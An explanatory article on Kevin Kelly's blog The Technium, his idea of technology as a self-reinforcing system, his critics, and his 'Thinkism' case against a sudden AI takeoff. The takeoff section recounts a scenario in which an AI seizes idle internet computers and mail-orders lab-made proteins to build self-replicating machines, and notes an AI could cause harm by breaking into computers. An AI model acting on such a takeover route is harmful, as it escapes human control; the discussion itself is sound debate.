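# The Technium: Kevin Kelly's blog, its ideas and its influence

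## Kevin Kelly and the history of the blog

The Technium is a blog about technology that the American writer and editor Kevin Kelly has run on his personal website since 2005. The name is Kelly's word for all human technology, including culture, law and social institutions, viewed as one interdependent system. Kelly, the founding executive editor of the magazine *Wired*, started the blog to develop a book in public. The book came out in October 2010 as *What Technology Wants*, and he continued the blog afterwards. In late 2026 most of its essays are about artificial intelligence.

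Kelly is a techno-optimist, someone who believes that technology does more good than harm over time and that more of it is the main way to improve life. He came to that view in an unusual way, because he owned almost no technology for the first half of his life.

### From Whole Earth to *Wired*

Kelly was born in Pennsylvania in 1952, left the University of Rhode Island after a year, and spent most of the 1970s as a photographer in remote parts of Asia. According to *Biography*, the career summary on his website, in 1979 he became a Christian after an experience in Jerusalem and then cycled 5,000 miles across the United States.

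Kelly edited the *Whole Earth Review* from 1984 to 1990. It was a small magazine with little money, the successor to *CoEvolution Quarterly* and related to the *Whole Earth Catalog*, which Stewart Brand had founded as a guide to tools for people who wanted to go back to the land. By Kelly's account, the *Review* was the first consumer magazine to report on virtual reality, artificial life and internet culture. He also sat on the board of the WELL, an online community that started in 1985 and gave many members their first experience of a computer network.

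The WELL changed Kelly's mind about technology, which he had thought of as big, industrial and grimy. He watched strangers online write for free and help one another, and it felt to him almost like an Amish barn-raising. He described this change in *What Technology Wants*, a 2010 talk at the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. The talk has the same title as his book.

That reaction was common in his circle, and the communication scholar Fred Turner wrote its history in *From Counterculture to Cyberculture* (2006). Turner follows the people around Brand from the communes of the 1960s to the computer industry of the 1990s. In the 1960s, many young Americans saw the computer as an instrument of the military and large corporations. Brand's network instead drew on cybernetics, the study of feedback and control in machines and living things, for the idea that people and their tools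 could form self-regulating systems with nobody in charge. In this view, a small computer was one more tool for living independently, like a wood stove or a well drill. Kelly is one of Turner's main cases. Turner describes him recruiting writers and editors from the WELL for *Wired* and bringing to the magazine the cybernetic outlook of the Whole Earth publications and their habit of treating a magazine as a network of contributors.

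Kelly began *Out of Control* in the year he left the *Review* and finished it after joining *Wired*. The long book describes how machines, economies and other large human-made systems are coming to behave like living things. Its model of intelligence is the beehive, where many simple parts produce clever behavior without a central planner. The book dates from 1994, though some references give 1992. According to Kelly's chronology, he researched and wrote it from 1990 to 1994, and *Publishers Weekly* reviewed it in June 1994. Steven Best and Douglas Kellner objected in a 1999 article that someone who sees society as a self-organizing system has little left to say about politics and power. Much of what Kelly later wrote on the blog is open to the same objection, since the technium is another, larger self-organizing system.

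Kelly's chronology lists him as founding executive editor of *Wired* from 1992 to 1999 and credits the idea for the magazine, which first appeared in January 1993, to Louis Rossetto and Jane Metcalfe. People often call him a co-founder, a less exact term that he also uses himself. At the Carnegie Council, he said *Wired* covered the culture around technology the way *Rolling Stone* covered the culture around music. The job put him in daily contact with people who were designing chips, software and drugs. After leaving, he started Cool Tools, a website that reviews one tool a day, in 2003, and The Technium two years later.

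### The first post

Kelly opened the blog with *My Search for the Meaning of Tech*, an essay about his inconsistency about technology. He reports that his family of five has no television, that he travels without a laptop, and that he finds "a spiritual strength" in keeping technology at arm's length. But he also says that many gadgets pass through his studio for review and a fair number stay. He had spent a year and a half reading the history of technology and the work of its critics, hoping to answer the question "How should I think about new technology when it comes along?"

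The essay also explains the blog's purpose. Kelly says he is writing a book about what technology means and will post "half-thoughts, notes, self-arguments, early drafts" while writing it. He asks readers to respond in the comments or by email, especially with unusual views and facts he has missed. He says he has already changed his mind several times and expects to do so again.

Kelly also declares his biases. He believes that there is progress in the large scale of things, that technology is good overall, and that there is a God, and he ranks the last as the most important for his outlook. By his own account, he was already optimistic when he started the blog and set out to support that view with evidence.

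The best date for the blog's launch is 2005, the year given in Kelly's chronology. The first post, "My Search for the Meaning of Tech", is undated. text-script-machine's *Time and the Technium* (2007), a reader's blog post, confirms that it was the first entry but gives no date, and its writer had only just discovered the site. Two other sources are consistent with 2005. A later essay on the blog links to an entry from February 2006, so the site was running by then, and *Kevin Kelly*, the list of articles on his website, shows that he published a piece already called "What Technology Wants" in *The Hollywood Reporter* in the fall of 2005. Myers, introducing Kelly in October 2010, spoke of ideas he had posted over "the past six years", which would mean 2004, but Myers may have been rounding up or counting some of the eighteen months of reading that came before the first post.

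### Drafting a book in public

Kelly developed his book on the blog partly because he had not planned to come up with the theory himself. He told a Carnegie Council audience that he thought of himself as more of an editor than a writer, and had hoped to find an academic who had technology figured out and simply interview that person. He found no one, so he spent some years thinking about it himself, and the blog let him do that in front of readers.

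Once the manuscript was done, Kelly (2010) wrote in *Year 2010*, "Writing in public is more work, but it makes the book better." By then he was also posting to nine other blogs, on subjects from documentary films to self-measurement.

John Battelle (2011) wrote in *Kevin Kelly's "What Technology Wants"* that the book took "five or so years to write", which matches a start in 2005. Battelle had worked closely with Kelly as a co-founding editor of *Wired*, and by his count they edited every word of more than fifty issues together. He found the book hard to digest, and described it as partly an argument and partly its author's "own unscratchable itch".

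Kirkus Reviews called the book a compilation of posts from The Technium, while Myers called it a "summation and refinement" of them. Her description better fits what Kelly said he was doing, since he had promised readers notes and early drafts and warned them that he would revise his views. By both accounts, the raw material appeared on the blog first, and readers can often find earlier versions of Kelly's positions there.

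His treatment of the Amish is a good example. The Amish are a Christian people, settled mostly in Pennsylvania and the Midwest, whose communities restrict modern technology. In the first post, Kelly remembers cycling through their tidy farmland and says he respects them for their "selective possessions". He compares their life with his own as a young man, when he owned a sleeping bag and some cameras. In 2009 he wrote an essay about them, "Amish Hackers", and the book has a chapter on the same subject.

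The title is provocative because most outsiders think of the Amish as people who stopped adopting new technology. Kelly is interested in how they decide what to adopt. According to the chapter summary in Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), Amish communities have early adopters who try new gadgets and report back on how the gadgets affect the rhythms of everyone's lives. The communities then judge a tool by its effect on how people live together rather than by how well it works, so they could reject a telephone that works perfectly.

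Kelly put the conclusion he drew from this most plainly in *Kelly, Kevin*, an interview with the website of the management writer Tom Peters around the time the book appeared. He tries to keep the technology in his own life to a minimum, choosing only the tools that most enhance his talents, and he thinks everyone should do the same. But he also wants to increase the amount of technology in the world, because people's gifts differ. Beethoven needed the piano and the symphony, and somewhere a child is growing up whose tool nobody has invented yet. The more tools there are, the better the odds that each person finds the few that suit them.

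This differs greatly from the first post, where the Amish stood for owning little. It also differs somewhat from the Amish approach, because they are willing to refuse a technology as a community and keep refusing it. Kelly told the same interviewer that bans do not work for long and that people can only delay a technology in one area for a while. He prefers to find a better use for a bad technology. His example is the pesticide DDT, which did great damage when farmers sprayed it over whole fields, but which he defends for malaria control when people use it sparingly around houses. He keeps the Amish practice of testing technologies and wants the testing to be constant, whereas a regulator typically tests a product once and approves it.

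The interview does not address one difficulty. An Amish early adopter's trial is meaningful because the community can reject the technology. A society that has accepted the technology as inevitable can still argue about how to use it, which Kelly thinks matters a great deal, but it is not deciding whether to adopt it. His rule also depends on other people to invent, buy and debug all the tools that the careful minimalist will pass over. Boing Boing's reviewer was untroubled by this and found the chapter "an inspiring call to arms" for people who want to choose their tools deliberately.

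### The blog in 2026

The Technium now runs under the motto "Making the Inevitable Obvious". Its posting rate has varied a good deal. *The Technium*, a page on the blog directory ooh.directory, counted 82 posts between July 2022 and early July 2024, with fifteen in January 2024 and none in two months, though some gaps may be errors in fetching the feed. By summer 2024 the latest entries were short lists of recommended links, some under forty words.

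Two years later, the long essays are back on a fairly regular schedule. RSS Parrot's *The Technium*, an automated relay of the blog's feed, lists ten between June 29 and October 12, 2026, including four in August, all published on Mondays at 11:00. The link lists come out on Fridays. At least six of the ten essays concern AI or robots. One argues that training AI models on copyrighted work should count as fair use, and another grew out of a bet with the writer Craig Mod about when robots will beat people at basketball. The rest include 88 prompts for long-term thinking and advice on what to do with a billion dollars.

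The front page in mid-November 2026 had the same mixture. At the top was *Slop Style* (2026), in which Kelly predicts that "slop", the current insult for inferior AI-made content, will become a style that people enjoy on its own terms, as happened with cartoons. Further down, he argues that AI is probably as centralized today as it will ever be, and that within about a decade an individual will be able to afford to train a model as capable as today's best. Between the two were pages from his sketchbook and a proposal for universal national service. Every American would serve for two years between the ages of 18 and 21, in the military or in civilian work such as teaching, construction or clearing brush to prevent wildfires. About nine million people would be serving at any time, and Kelly estimates the cost at roughly $450 billion a year. He mentions AI only once, in the costing, where he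 suggests that outdoor work and health care will be among the last jobs it replaces.

Kelly also publishes on the newsletter platform Substack. *New Units of Knowledge* (Kelly, 2026), an essay on what people will still want from one another once everyone has a capable AI, appeared there on November 9 as well as on the blog. The Substack copy links to Substack copies of his other recent essays, so subscribers can follow the whole argument without visiting The Technium.

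Kelly posted *Thinkism*, his best-known case against a sudden leap from AI, on The Technium on September 29, 2008. The site's data show that the page was last modified on November 21, 2025, and the text now contains Substack's image code. Most likely Kelly reissued the essay on Substack and pasted that version back into the blog. The data do not show which words changed, if any did. Any changes would matter because the essay makes predictions, and Kelly helped found Long Bets, a forum for public wagers about the future, on the principle that "when you are wrong it should hurt". An archived copy is a safer source for judging what he wrote in 2008.

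## What the technium is and what it is said to want

Kelly coined "technium" because he thought existing words were inadequate. "Technology" usually means a set of tools, such as hammers, phones and software. "Culture" is broader, but he thought it didn't convey that the whole had momentum of its own. The technium includes everything that either word covers, plus the connections among those things. *The Technium and the 7th Kingdom of Life* (Kelly, 2007), a talk on the website Edge, compares individual technologies to species and the technium to the ecosystem they form. A warehouse with one copy of every tool ever made would not contain a technium, because none of the tools would be powering, repairing or producing any of the others.

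In the book, Kelly calls the technium's essential quality "a self-reinforcing system of creation". In a passage that organism.earth reproduces, he writes that the feedback loops among tools, machines and ideas at some point became so dense that the system gained "a bit of independence". The Common Reader, a magazine from Washington University in St. Louis, says he rejected the word "culture" and reluctantly coined "technium" because of this independence.

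Almost anything useful that a mind produces can belong to the technium. *Book Notes* (2012), a blogger's selection of passages from the book, includes one that puts a Shakespeare sonnet in the same category as the iPod. In *A Severe Maverick Complex*, a hostile review in *The New Republic*, Evgeny Morozov (2011) objects that a category this wide makes it hard to say anything about technology. A poor country may have to choose between cheap laptops and more teachers, and a word that covers both does not help it decide. He also accuses Kelly of switching definitions, counting law and education as technology when he praises its record but meaning gadgets when he recommends more of it. This objection is a good one, and it applies to all of Kelly's claims that technology is good.

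Kelly also calls the technium the seventh kingdom of life. He counts six kingdoms, following the biologist Lynn Margulis and others, and adds technology because it grew out of the animal kingdom. In the Edge talk he says that technology resembles life in that its designs mutate, its general forms give way to specialized ones, and its complexity, diversity and energy density rise over time. One large difference, he says, is that technologies almost never go extinct. He estimates that five thousand Americans still make about a million stone arrowheads a year, and says that the owner of a Stanley steam car can buy a newly made valve.

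The label works better as an analogy than as a classification. Members of a biological kingdom share ancestors, but a steam valve has no ancestors in that sense. If hardly any technologies die out, selection must also work very differently on them than on species.

### The argument

When Kelly says that technology wants something, he means that the system has a lasting tendency, which need not involve a conscious wish. His case comes down to four claims:

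1. Technologies depend on one another and so form a single system.
2. A system can have its own agenda while depending on another system to survive.
3. The technium moves toward complexity, diversity and specialization, and much of its path is inevitable.
4. More technology gives people more choices, which is good.

### Technologies as one system

Technologies depend on one another. Cars need roads, fuel stations and traffic laws, and each new driver makes those more worth having, which makes life without a car harder. Kelly told Lawler in an interview for the magazine *Orion* that every new idea needs the support of four or five others.

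The dispute is over how much autonomy this gives the technium. Joseph Reagle, reviewing the book on his website, reads Kelly as a determinist who gives the technium significant autonomy and says it seeks its own level of organization. His main complaint is that Kelly barely engages with decades of scholarship on these questions. In an appendix, for example, Kelly recommends a good collection of essays on technological determinism but does not discuss its arguments.

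The omission matters because that literature offers rival explanations. Morozov's example is the QWERTY keyboard, which he considers worse than the later Dvorak layout, though some economists dispute that. By the time Dvorak was available, offices had trained their typists on QWERTY and did not want to pay to retrain them. This is the kind of feedback loop Kelly describes, so it supports his picture of a connected system. But the cost of retraining explains the whole outcome, and saying that the technium wanted QWERTY adds nothing to the explanation.

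Kelly answers the charge of determinism by saying that only the outline of technology's development is fixed. He distinguishes developmental change, which is predictable, from evolutionary change, which is not. Anyone can predict that a child will become a teenager, but not what kind. In a 2014 Edge talk, he applied this distinction to civilizations on other planets, where he would expect pottery before electronics. The historian Edward Tenner sides with Kelly in *Technophilia's Big Tent*, reading Kelly's book as a plea for better choices within a change that will happen anyway.

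### Dependence and autonomy

In a blog post, *Humans Are the Sex Organs of Technology*, Kelly gives three arguments against the objection that the technium can't be autonomous because it would stop if people did. First, human minds would die without animal bodies, yet they have aims that the rest of biology lacks, so dependence does not rule out an agenda. Second, a two-year-old needs its parents but still has its own demands. Third, technology is becoming less dependent on people. They are its reproductive organs for now, but chips already help design chips, and he expects machines to reproduce themselves eventually. He concedes that no technology yet reproduces or sustains itself alone.

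Readers were unconvinced when the site Next Nature republished the post. One suggested replacing "technology" with "carrots" to see whether the argument still worked. That is a fair test of the comparison with the mind, which shows only that a dependent system could have an agenda. There is separate evidence that minds have agendas, since people state their aims and act on them. Kelly's evidence for the technium is that technology makes people richer and gives them more leisure, which leads to more technology. Such feedback is not enough to show an agenda, since money in a savings account also grows by feedback.

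If a want is just a lasting tendency, the savings account has one too, and Kelly's claim is true but modest. His practical advice depends on a stronger claim. In the 2007 talk he proposed raising the technium like a child, with people working out their own values, embedding them in the system and then gradually letting go. A parent can let go because a child can come to understand what is right, but a tendency to expand gives no such assurance. Kelly still holds the idea and now applies it to machines that might plausibly learn values. In *A Catechism for Robots*, Kelly (2026) drafted answers for robots with memory and considerable autonomy, telling them to heed humans who are doing good and to challenge those who intend harm.

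### Does evolution have a direction?

Kelly traces the technium's direction back to the Big Bang, as part of a trend he calls exotropy, the local growth of order and complexity. A living thing takes in energy, builds order inside itself and releases a greater amount of disorder outside, so total entropy still rises, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. Kelly sees galaxies, planets, life, minds and technology as successive stages of this trend. Physics allows such pockets of order to form, but that does not mean they must keep getting more complex.

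Jerry Coyne, an evolutionary biologist, attacked the biological part of Kelly's argument in "Better All the Time", his November 2010 review for *The New York Times*. Following the paleontologist Stephen Jay Gould, he argued that evolution depends heavily on accidents, such as the meteorite that killed the dinosaurs and gave mammals their chance. Average complexity has risen, but no built-in drive is needed to explain this. The first organisms were about as simple as life can be, so at first life could only become more complex. Much of life has stayed microbial, and fleas and tapeworms became simpler than their ancestors.

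Kelly knows that his view is unorthodox. *My NYT review of What Technology Wants* (2010), a post on Coyne's blog, recounts an event at the New York Public Library where the journalist Robert Krulwich told Kelly that most orthodox biologists see no inherent direction in evolution. Kelly replied, "Well, they're wrong!" A better reply would be that scientists still argue over how repeatable evolution is, as Coyne grants in his review. Wolves and the thylacine, an Australian marsupial, separately evolved similar doglike bodies.

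But repeatable body shapes fall far short of showing a universal drive, and Kelly may not need biology at all. A commenter on Coyne's post pointed out that economic competition and war already push technology toward whatever people consider better. Unlike mutations, engineers aim at improvements. This would give technology a direction without giving the universe one, but it would not satisfy Kelly, who told Lawler that he thinks of God as the mind increasing the universe's complexity. A blog post in The New Atlantis compares this idea to the "Life Force" that George Bernard Shaw preached a century earlier.

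### What the light bulb proves

Kelly's best evidence for inevitability is that the same invention tends to appear in several places at nearly the same time. He told Lawler that this is the norm in science and the reason patents exist. In the book he counts at least two dozen inventors of the light bulb.

By the late 1870s an inventor could get electric current, good glassware and a mercury pump strong enough to remove the air that would burn up a thin carbon filament. People in cities wanted a better indoor light than gas. Joseph Swan in England and Thomas Edison in the United States both demonstrated carbon-filament lamps within about a year. Without Edison, the world would still have had electric light at about the same time.

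The case shows that no single inventor was necessary and that the lamp was very likely once the parts and the demand existed, but not that the parts themselves had to exist. Suppose a technology needs ten earlier steps, each 90 percent likely once the previous one has happened. The chance of all ten is about 35 percent. Kelly could reply, perhaps rightly, that a step missed in one century will come in the next. But that is a claim about what happens eventually, and inventions arriving within a year of each other are little evidence for it.

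The inventors were also not independent. They read the same science and sold to similar customers, and Coyne adds that human brains work in similar ways. Two dozen inventors in one connected civilization are therefore closer to one trial than to twenty-four independent trials.

Isolated continents provide a better test. Kelly cites the blowgun and the abacus, which appeared separately on different continents. Coyne counters with the wheel, which he says reached the Americas only with Europeans. In fact, people in ancient Mexico made small clay animals with wheels, but they had no carts. Kelly could count the toys as the same invention, since he holds that only an invention's "conceptual essence" is inevitable. A critic could answer that a continent without carts followed a different path for thousands of years. Coyne complains that a theory this general can never be disproved, and Early Indications'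 *Review Essay* (2010) also calls the core hypothesis untestable. The blogger Jason Collins asks in *Kelly's What Technology Wants* how long Africa or Australia would have kept developing separately if industrializing Europe had never reached them.

The evidence supports a limited version of Kelly's claim, in which many inventions become likely once their ingredients are in place and some have to come before others, but not the idea that the whole technium follows a fixed path.

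### More choices

Kelly agrees with critics that technology creates about as many problems as it solves, but he denies that it is neutral. In the 2014 talk he gave the example of a stone hammer, which can be used to build a shelter or kill a person. Nobody had that choice before the hammer existed. Kelly considers the new choice good in itself, and he thinks this makes technology's overall effect slightly positive. He even calls increasing the world's technology a moral obligation.

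The problem with the hammer example is that one person may gain the choice while someone else gets hit. Morozov gives a real case from Kenya, where mobile phones let corrupt policemen take bribes in virtual currency, which is harder to trace than cash. This gives the police more options but leaves the public worse off. A useful count of options has to include who gained them and how they use them.

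The New Atlantis post questions whether people can refuse technology. In the Orion interview, Kelly said that "we don't really have the option of ignoring" distracting devices, and moments later that there should always be a way to opt out. The post calls this a contradiction, and adds that Kelly doesn't say how many people should opt out or how many are too poor to take part. The full interview largely resolves the contradiction, since Kelly means that individuals can opt out but will always be a niche, while society as a whole will not opt out. The criticism about poverty still holds, because Kelly's frequent example of villagers moving to cities for more choices shows what they hope for but not what they can afford when they arrive.

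He is also less consistent about bans than his principle suggests. He told Lawler he had not found any technology that should be prohibited. When pressed on germ warfare, he said he would prohibit technology that kills people, but then decided that nuclear weapons are acceptable so long as nobody uses them.

### "The Unabomber Was Right"

The hardest test for the theory comes from Ted Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", who accepted most of it but drew the opposite conclusion. He killed three people and injured 23 with bombs he built in a Montana cabin, partly to get his 35,000-word manifesto against industrial society published. Kelly discussed the manifesto at length in *The Unabomber Was Right*, a post that Boing Boing covered in February 2009. Kelly condemns the murders throughout, but he wrote in the book, in a passage quoted in Overcoming Bias' *What Tech Wants*, that the manifesto often states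 the case for the technium's autonomy better than he can.

Kaczynski argues that technology is a single system that people cannot accept or reject in parts, and that it reshapes human behavior to meet its own needs. A new device is optional at first, but society reorganizes around it until people have to use it. Eventually they depend on machines for so many decisions that switching them off would be suicidal. He concludes that revolutionaries must destroy the system because reform only strengthens it.

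Kelly agrees with much of Kaczynski's argument. He accepts that "technical necessity" steers the technium and that optional technologies can become compulsory, as vaccination and traffic lights did. He also finds the passage on dependence hard to argue against. But he rejects the premise that technology reduces freedom. He argues that Kaczynski could hoe his potatoes at any hour but had little else to choose from in his shack, and that people all over the world leave similar shacks for cities. Kelly also objects that the anti-civilization writers describe no life that others would want, and that the collapse they hope for would kill billions.

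The last objection defeats Kaczynski's program, whatever one thinks of the technium. The argument about freedom is weaker because Kaczynski uses the word to mean control over the conditions of one's own life, while Kelly uses it to mean the number of options available. A person could gain many options and still lose control over those conditions.

Kelly also treats our "continued embrace of more technology" as evidence that people have weighed the drawbacks and found them worth accepting. This is limited evidence, because he has granted that people often end up with no practical way to refuse. Migration is better evidence, since the migrants know village life and many could go back. But Kelly says they are under the spell of poverty, and people fleeing poverty may want an income more than they want choices.

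### The idea in 2026

In *Your Most Improbable Life* (2026), Kelly applies the theory to individual lives. He argues that because exotropy moves the universe toward ever less likely arrangements, people should try to become the most improbable version of themselves. He gives the example of a deck of cards, which will almost never land as a tower when thrown into the air. But as he acknowledges, any particular order of 52 shuffled cards is also improbable, with a chance of about one in 8 × 10^67. The tower is special because so few arrangements count as towers and because somebody wanted one. Improbability alone therefore cannot tell a person what to aim for, since a very unusual criminal career would also be improbable. The advice to develop one's own mix of talents is sensible, but it does not depend on Kelly's account of the universe.

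*AIs Want to Be Honest*, another 2026 essay, gives Kelly's clearest account of what he means by a want. He equates it with an attractor, a state to which a system tends to return. He suspects that large language models, AI systems trained on large amounts of text, have an attractor toward truth. True statements support one another across textbooks, maps and novels, so a false statement should fit badly with the rest of what a model has learned. He attributes models' fabrications to creativity, which engineers have to restrain.

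This definition is an improvement because it could be tested by pushing a model toward falsehood and seeing whether it drifts back. Kelly reports no such test. He relies partly on Anthropic's model Claude telling him that correct answers feel more complete, but a model's description of its own workings is weak evidence. He also cites its eagerness to answer dangerous questions accurately, which could equally show a tendency to be helpful.

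In *What if the weakest assumption may be equating coherence with truth?*, a comment on the Substack version, a reader called Yoshi pointed out that geocentrism and racial pseudoscience were coherent too. Another reader replied that science tests its claims in a way that popular agreement does not. That difference is real, but a model trained on both kinds of text still has to learn it. A third reader expected commercial and political pressure to make AI less honest, as he thought it had made news organizations. Kelly allows for this, writing that the bias toward truth was "not inevitable" and took deliberate work by engineers and philosophers, and that honesty is not enough to make an AI good. In the book, he treated what technology wants as nearly the same as what is inevitable, but here he treats a want as something people can choose to build.

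He made fewer concessions when he reread *Out of Control*, his 1994 book on self-organizing systems. *Still Out of Control* (2021), which he updated in May 2026, retracts only the title, which he now finds too negative. He calls neural networks, the technology behind today's AI, the prime example of the decentralized systems he described. That description fits how the networks work, since no single unit holds the answer, better than how they are trained, since a company sets one objective for the whole network. The 2021 version called the book's ideas foundational to the internet "and especially to crypto", but the update says "modernity" instead.

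In both versions, Kelly admits that we lack even "a decent theoretical idea" of why exotropic systems endure and grow, and that we have no working measure of complexity. He had expected an answer to at least one such question by now. Without a measure, nobody can check whether the technium is becoming more complex in the way he says. There is also little reason to assume that the trend will continue without a theory to explain it.

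## Why Kelly doubts a sudden leap from AI

The Singularity is a supposed point at which machines smarter than people improve themselves so fast that nobody can foresee the future beyond it. It depends on a feedback loop in which an AI that is good at designing AI builds one that is even better at it, and so on. People who expect this disagree about how fast it would happen. Those who expect a fast takeoff think AI could go from roughly human level to vastly superhuman within days, weeks or months.

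Kelly accepts that such machines are possible but doubts that AI will bring a sudden leap. He published his best-known argument against it on the blog in September 2008, when the idea still interested mostly futurists.

### The day after

Kelly concedes at the start of *Thinkism* (2008) that he sees nothing in physics or the human mind that would stop people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. He thinks it could arrive well before 2045, the latest date he gives for the predicted Singularity. He bet that it would emerge on the web through Google, rather than come from Apple, IBM or "two unknown guys in a garage." His recent blog essay *Why Are LLMs Smart?* lists Google among the leading developers, alongside Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, three companies that did not exist in 2008.

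He then asks readers to imagine that people recognize a smarter-than-human AI on February 12, 2045, the 97th birthday of the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who popularized the Singularity. Kelly says "not much" would happen the next day.

He contrasts this with a scenario from the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that wanted to bring about the Singularity safely. In it, the AI takes over the internet's idle computers within hours, spends a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to a dozen labs that make protein fragments. The fragments arrive by FedEx two days later. Once mixed, they assemble into a microscopic machine that can build more advanced ones.

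Kelly says the idea of a sudden leap from AI confuses intelligence with work. Nobody fully understands how cells age, and he argues that no mind could find out just by reading every published paper, because the papers don't contain the necessary data. Someone has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years because a smarter experimenter can't speed up a cell's metabolism. Likewise, physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Computer models run quickly, but researchers still have to check them against real cells, which don't speed up. Kelly calls the belief that intelligence alone can overcome these limits "thinkism". He does expect a superhuman AI to accelerate science, and hopes it will do so significantly.

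The scenario Kelly attacks includes a dozen labs and a courier, so it doesn't rely on thought alone. Its weak point is the assumption that the AI's design works on the first try, and Kelly is right to doubt that.

But Kelly goes further than his argument supports when he tells readers that they can relax and needn't worry about the Singularity in their lifetimes. The need for experiments makes a transformation in two days very unlikely, and perhaps one in a year too. It doesn't rule out one in fifteen years, which most of his readers would live to see. His examples are also all benefits, such as cures and fusion power, but an AI could do harm by breaking into computers, without having to wait for cells to grow.

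### Fewer and faster experiments

*Think Twice* (2013), a long reply to Kelly, accepts that science needs experiments but disputes how many it needs and how long they must take.

People could have made some inventions much earlier than they did. The Greeks and Romans had everything they needed for a hot-air balloon, but the first historic flight was in 1783. Around 100 BC someone built the Antikythera mechanism, which used about thirty bronze gears to show the positions of the sun, moon and planets. No one made anything of similar complexity for more than 1,400 years. A smarter mind might find many such missed opportunities in today's journals.

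The reply also argues that clever minds need less data. In one study, half of the participants recognized a portrait of Napoleon that was only six pixels by seven, or about 168 bits. The example is weaker than it looks, since those people had seen Napoleon many times before and could rely on that earlier data.

An AI could run experiments faster, use less material, run many at once and choose better ones. Robotic systems already perform 1,536 chemical tests in one cycle, using 23 billionths of a liter of each compound. An AI could make thousands or millions of copies of itself to do the work. Once it had checked a simulation against reality, it could run the simulation at computer speed. It might also find an easier route to the goal. For example, repairing the damage of aging faster than it builds up might be enough to extend life, without the understanding of how cells age that Kelly assumes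 is necessary.

The reply cites World War II as historical evidence, crediting it with producing radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. But British engineers were already building radar stations in the late 1930s, and a German jet flew days before the invasion of Poland. Still, the Manhattan Project shows that money and concentrated talent can greatly speed up experimental work.

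When each experiment depends on the result of the last, running experiments in parallel helps less, and the total time is roughly the number of rounds multiplied by the length of each. Kelly shows that some rounds have a minimum length, while his critic's best argument is that a smarter researcher needs fewer rounds. Cutting twenty year-long rounds to four would shorten a project from twenty years to four, even though cells would divide no faster. That would transform medicine, but it would be very different from the FedEx scenario.

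The reply also describes minds running ten million times faster than ours, which would experience as much time in about two hours as has passed since the founding of Rome. The figure comes from comparing how often neurons and computer chips fire, which is a poor measure of thinking speed. Even if such minds existed, a twelve-week drug trial would still take twelve weeks, which would feel to them like more than two million years. As thinking gets faster, waiting for results takes up a larger share of the total time.

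### Predictions and lifespans

Kelly had another reason for suspicion, which he mentions only in passing in *Thinkism*. In a 2007 post, "The Maes-Garreau Point," he argued that forecasters tend to place the technology they hope for just inside their own lifetimes. Pattie Maes, a computer scientist at MIT, had collected predictions from people who expected to upload their minds into computers, and found that each person's date fell at about the time they would turn seventy. Kelly named the pattern after her and the journalist Joel Garreau, who had noticed something similar. Kurzweil is a good example, since according to Kelly he was taking 250 pills a day in the hope of living to 97.

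Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the idea on AI forecasts in *How We're Predicting AI* (2012). They compared 95 predictions with dates, from a collection going back to 1950, with the forecasters' life expectancies. They found no sign that the dates clustered just before the forecasters' expected deaths. But about a third of the predictions put AI 15 to 25 years ahead, whenever the forecaster made them, which is near enough to seem important but too far off for anyone to check soon.

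Maes may still have been right about her group, since people who hope to escape death by uploading have an unusually personal stake in the date. But Kelly's explanation doesn't hold for AI forecasts in general. Even if it did, it would be weak evidence that a given forecast is wrong, because a hopeful person can be right.

### Is there such a thing as "smarter than humans"?

Kelly broadened his case in 2017 with "The Myth of a Superhuman AI," an essay for *Wired*. He listed five assumptions behind the expectation of a superhuman AI arriving soon, and answered each of them:

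1. AI is already becoming smarter than people at an exponential rate. Kelly replies that intelligence has many dimensions, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning.
2. AI will have general-purpose intelligence like ours. Kelly says human minds aren't general-purpose either.
3. People can reproduce human intelligence in silicon. Kelly expects cost to limit how closely other materials can imitate a brain.
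4. Intelligence can grow without limit. Kelly sees no evidence for this.
5. A superintelligence could solve most of our problems. Kelly says intelligence is only one ingredient of progress, which is the argument of *Thinkism* again.

A blogger at The New Atlantis who dislikes Kelly's futurism called the essay great because it attacks the habit of treating intelligence as a single quantity.

That habit deserves criticism, but the criticism doesn't rule out a takeoff. Kelly points out that squirrels remember where they buried thousands of acorns, which most people couldn't do. People still decide what happens to forests, because they are better at the skills that give them that power. Similarly, an AI wouldn't have to beat humans on every dimension to start the loop. Being much better at AI research would be enough. The second reply also looks weaker now that a single language model writes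 software, discusses philosophy and works on mathematics.

The fourth is an open question. Asia Times describes a conjecture by the AI researcher François Chollet that improving intelligence is like making a ball rounder, so that past some point there is little left to gain. Kelly makes a related guess in *Why Are LLMs Smart?* that making neural networks ever larger will bring diminishing returns.

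Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* examines the best-known data on this, a 2020 OpenAI study of how a language model's prediction error falls as developers add computing power. The error falls steadily, roughly in proportion to computing power raised to the power of −0.05, so halving it takes 2^20, or about a million, times as much computing. However, a small drop in prediction error can bring a large gain in ability, and engineers keep getting more out of the same hardware. In *Most Improbable Agent of You*, another essay on the blog, Kelly says the computing needed for a given capability halves about every eight months. Twenty such halvings, enough to offset the factor of a million, would take about thirteen years.

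### Evidence from laboratories and software

Mathematics is the clearest exception to Kelly's argument, because it needs no laboratory. In November 2026, AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof also counts against Kelly's view in *Why Are LLMs Smart?* that today's models rely mainly on encyclopedic knowledge and probably can't reach human levels of insight without a new design.

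Both sides can cite AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes that proteins fold into. In 2020 it succeeded at a version of the problem that the AI in the FedEx scenario solves in an afternoon. As Kelly would have expected, its developers trained it on well over a hundred thousand structures that laboratories had worked out since the 1970s. But by 2022 it had predicted about 200 million more without new experiments on each one, which fits the argument in *Think Twice*.

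AI can speed up the design of a drug, but testing the drug on people still takes years. Insilico Medicine used AI to choose a target in the body and design a molecule, rentosertib, for a disease that scars the lungs. The company says it took about 18 months to get from the target to a candidate drug, which is fast for the industry. Testing it on people took longer. In 2025 *Nature Medicine* published results from 71 patients who had taken the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. Lung capacity rose by an average of 98 milliliters at the highest dose and fell by 20 milliliters on the placebo. A trial that small can't establish that a drug works, and larger ones take years.

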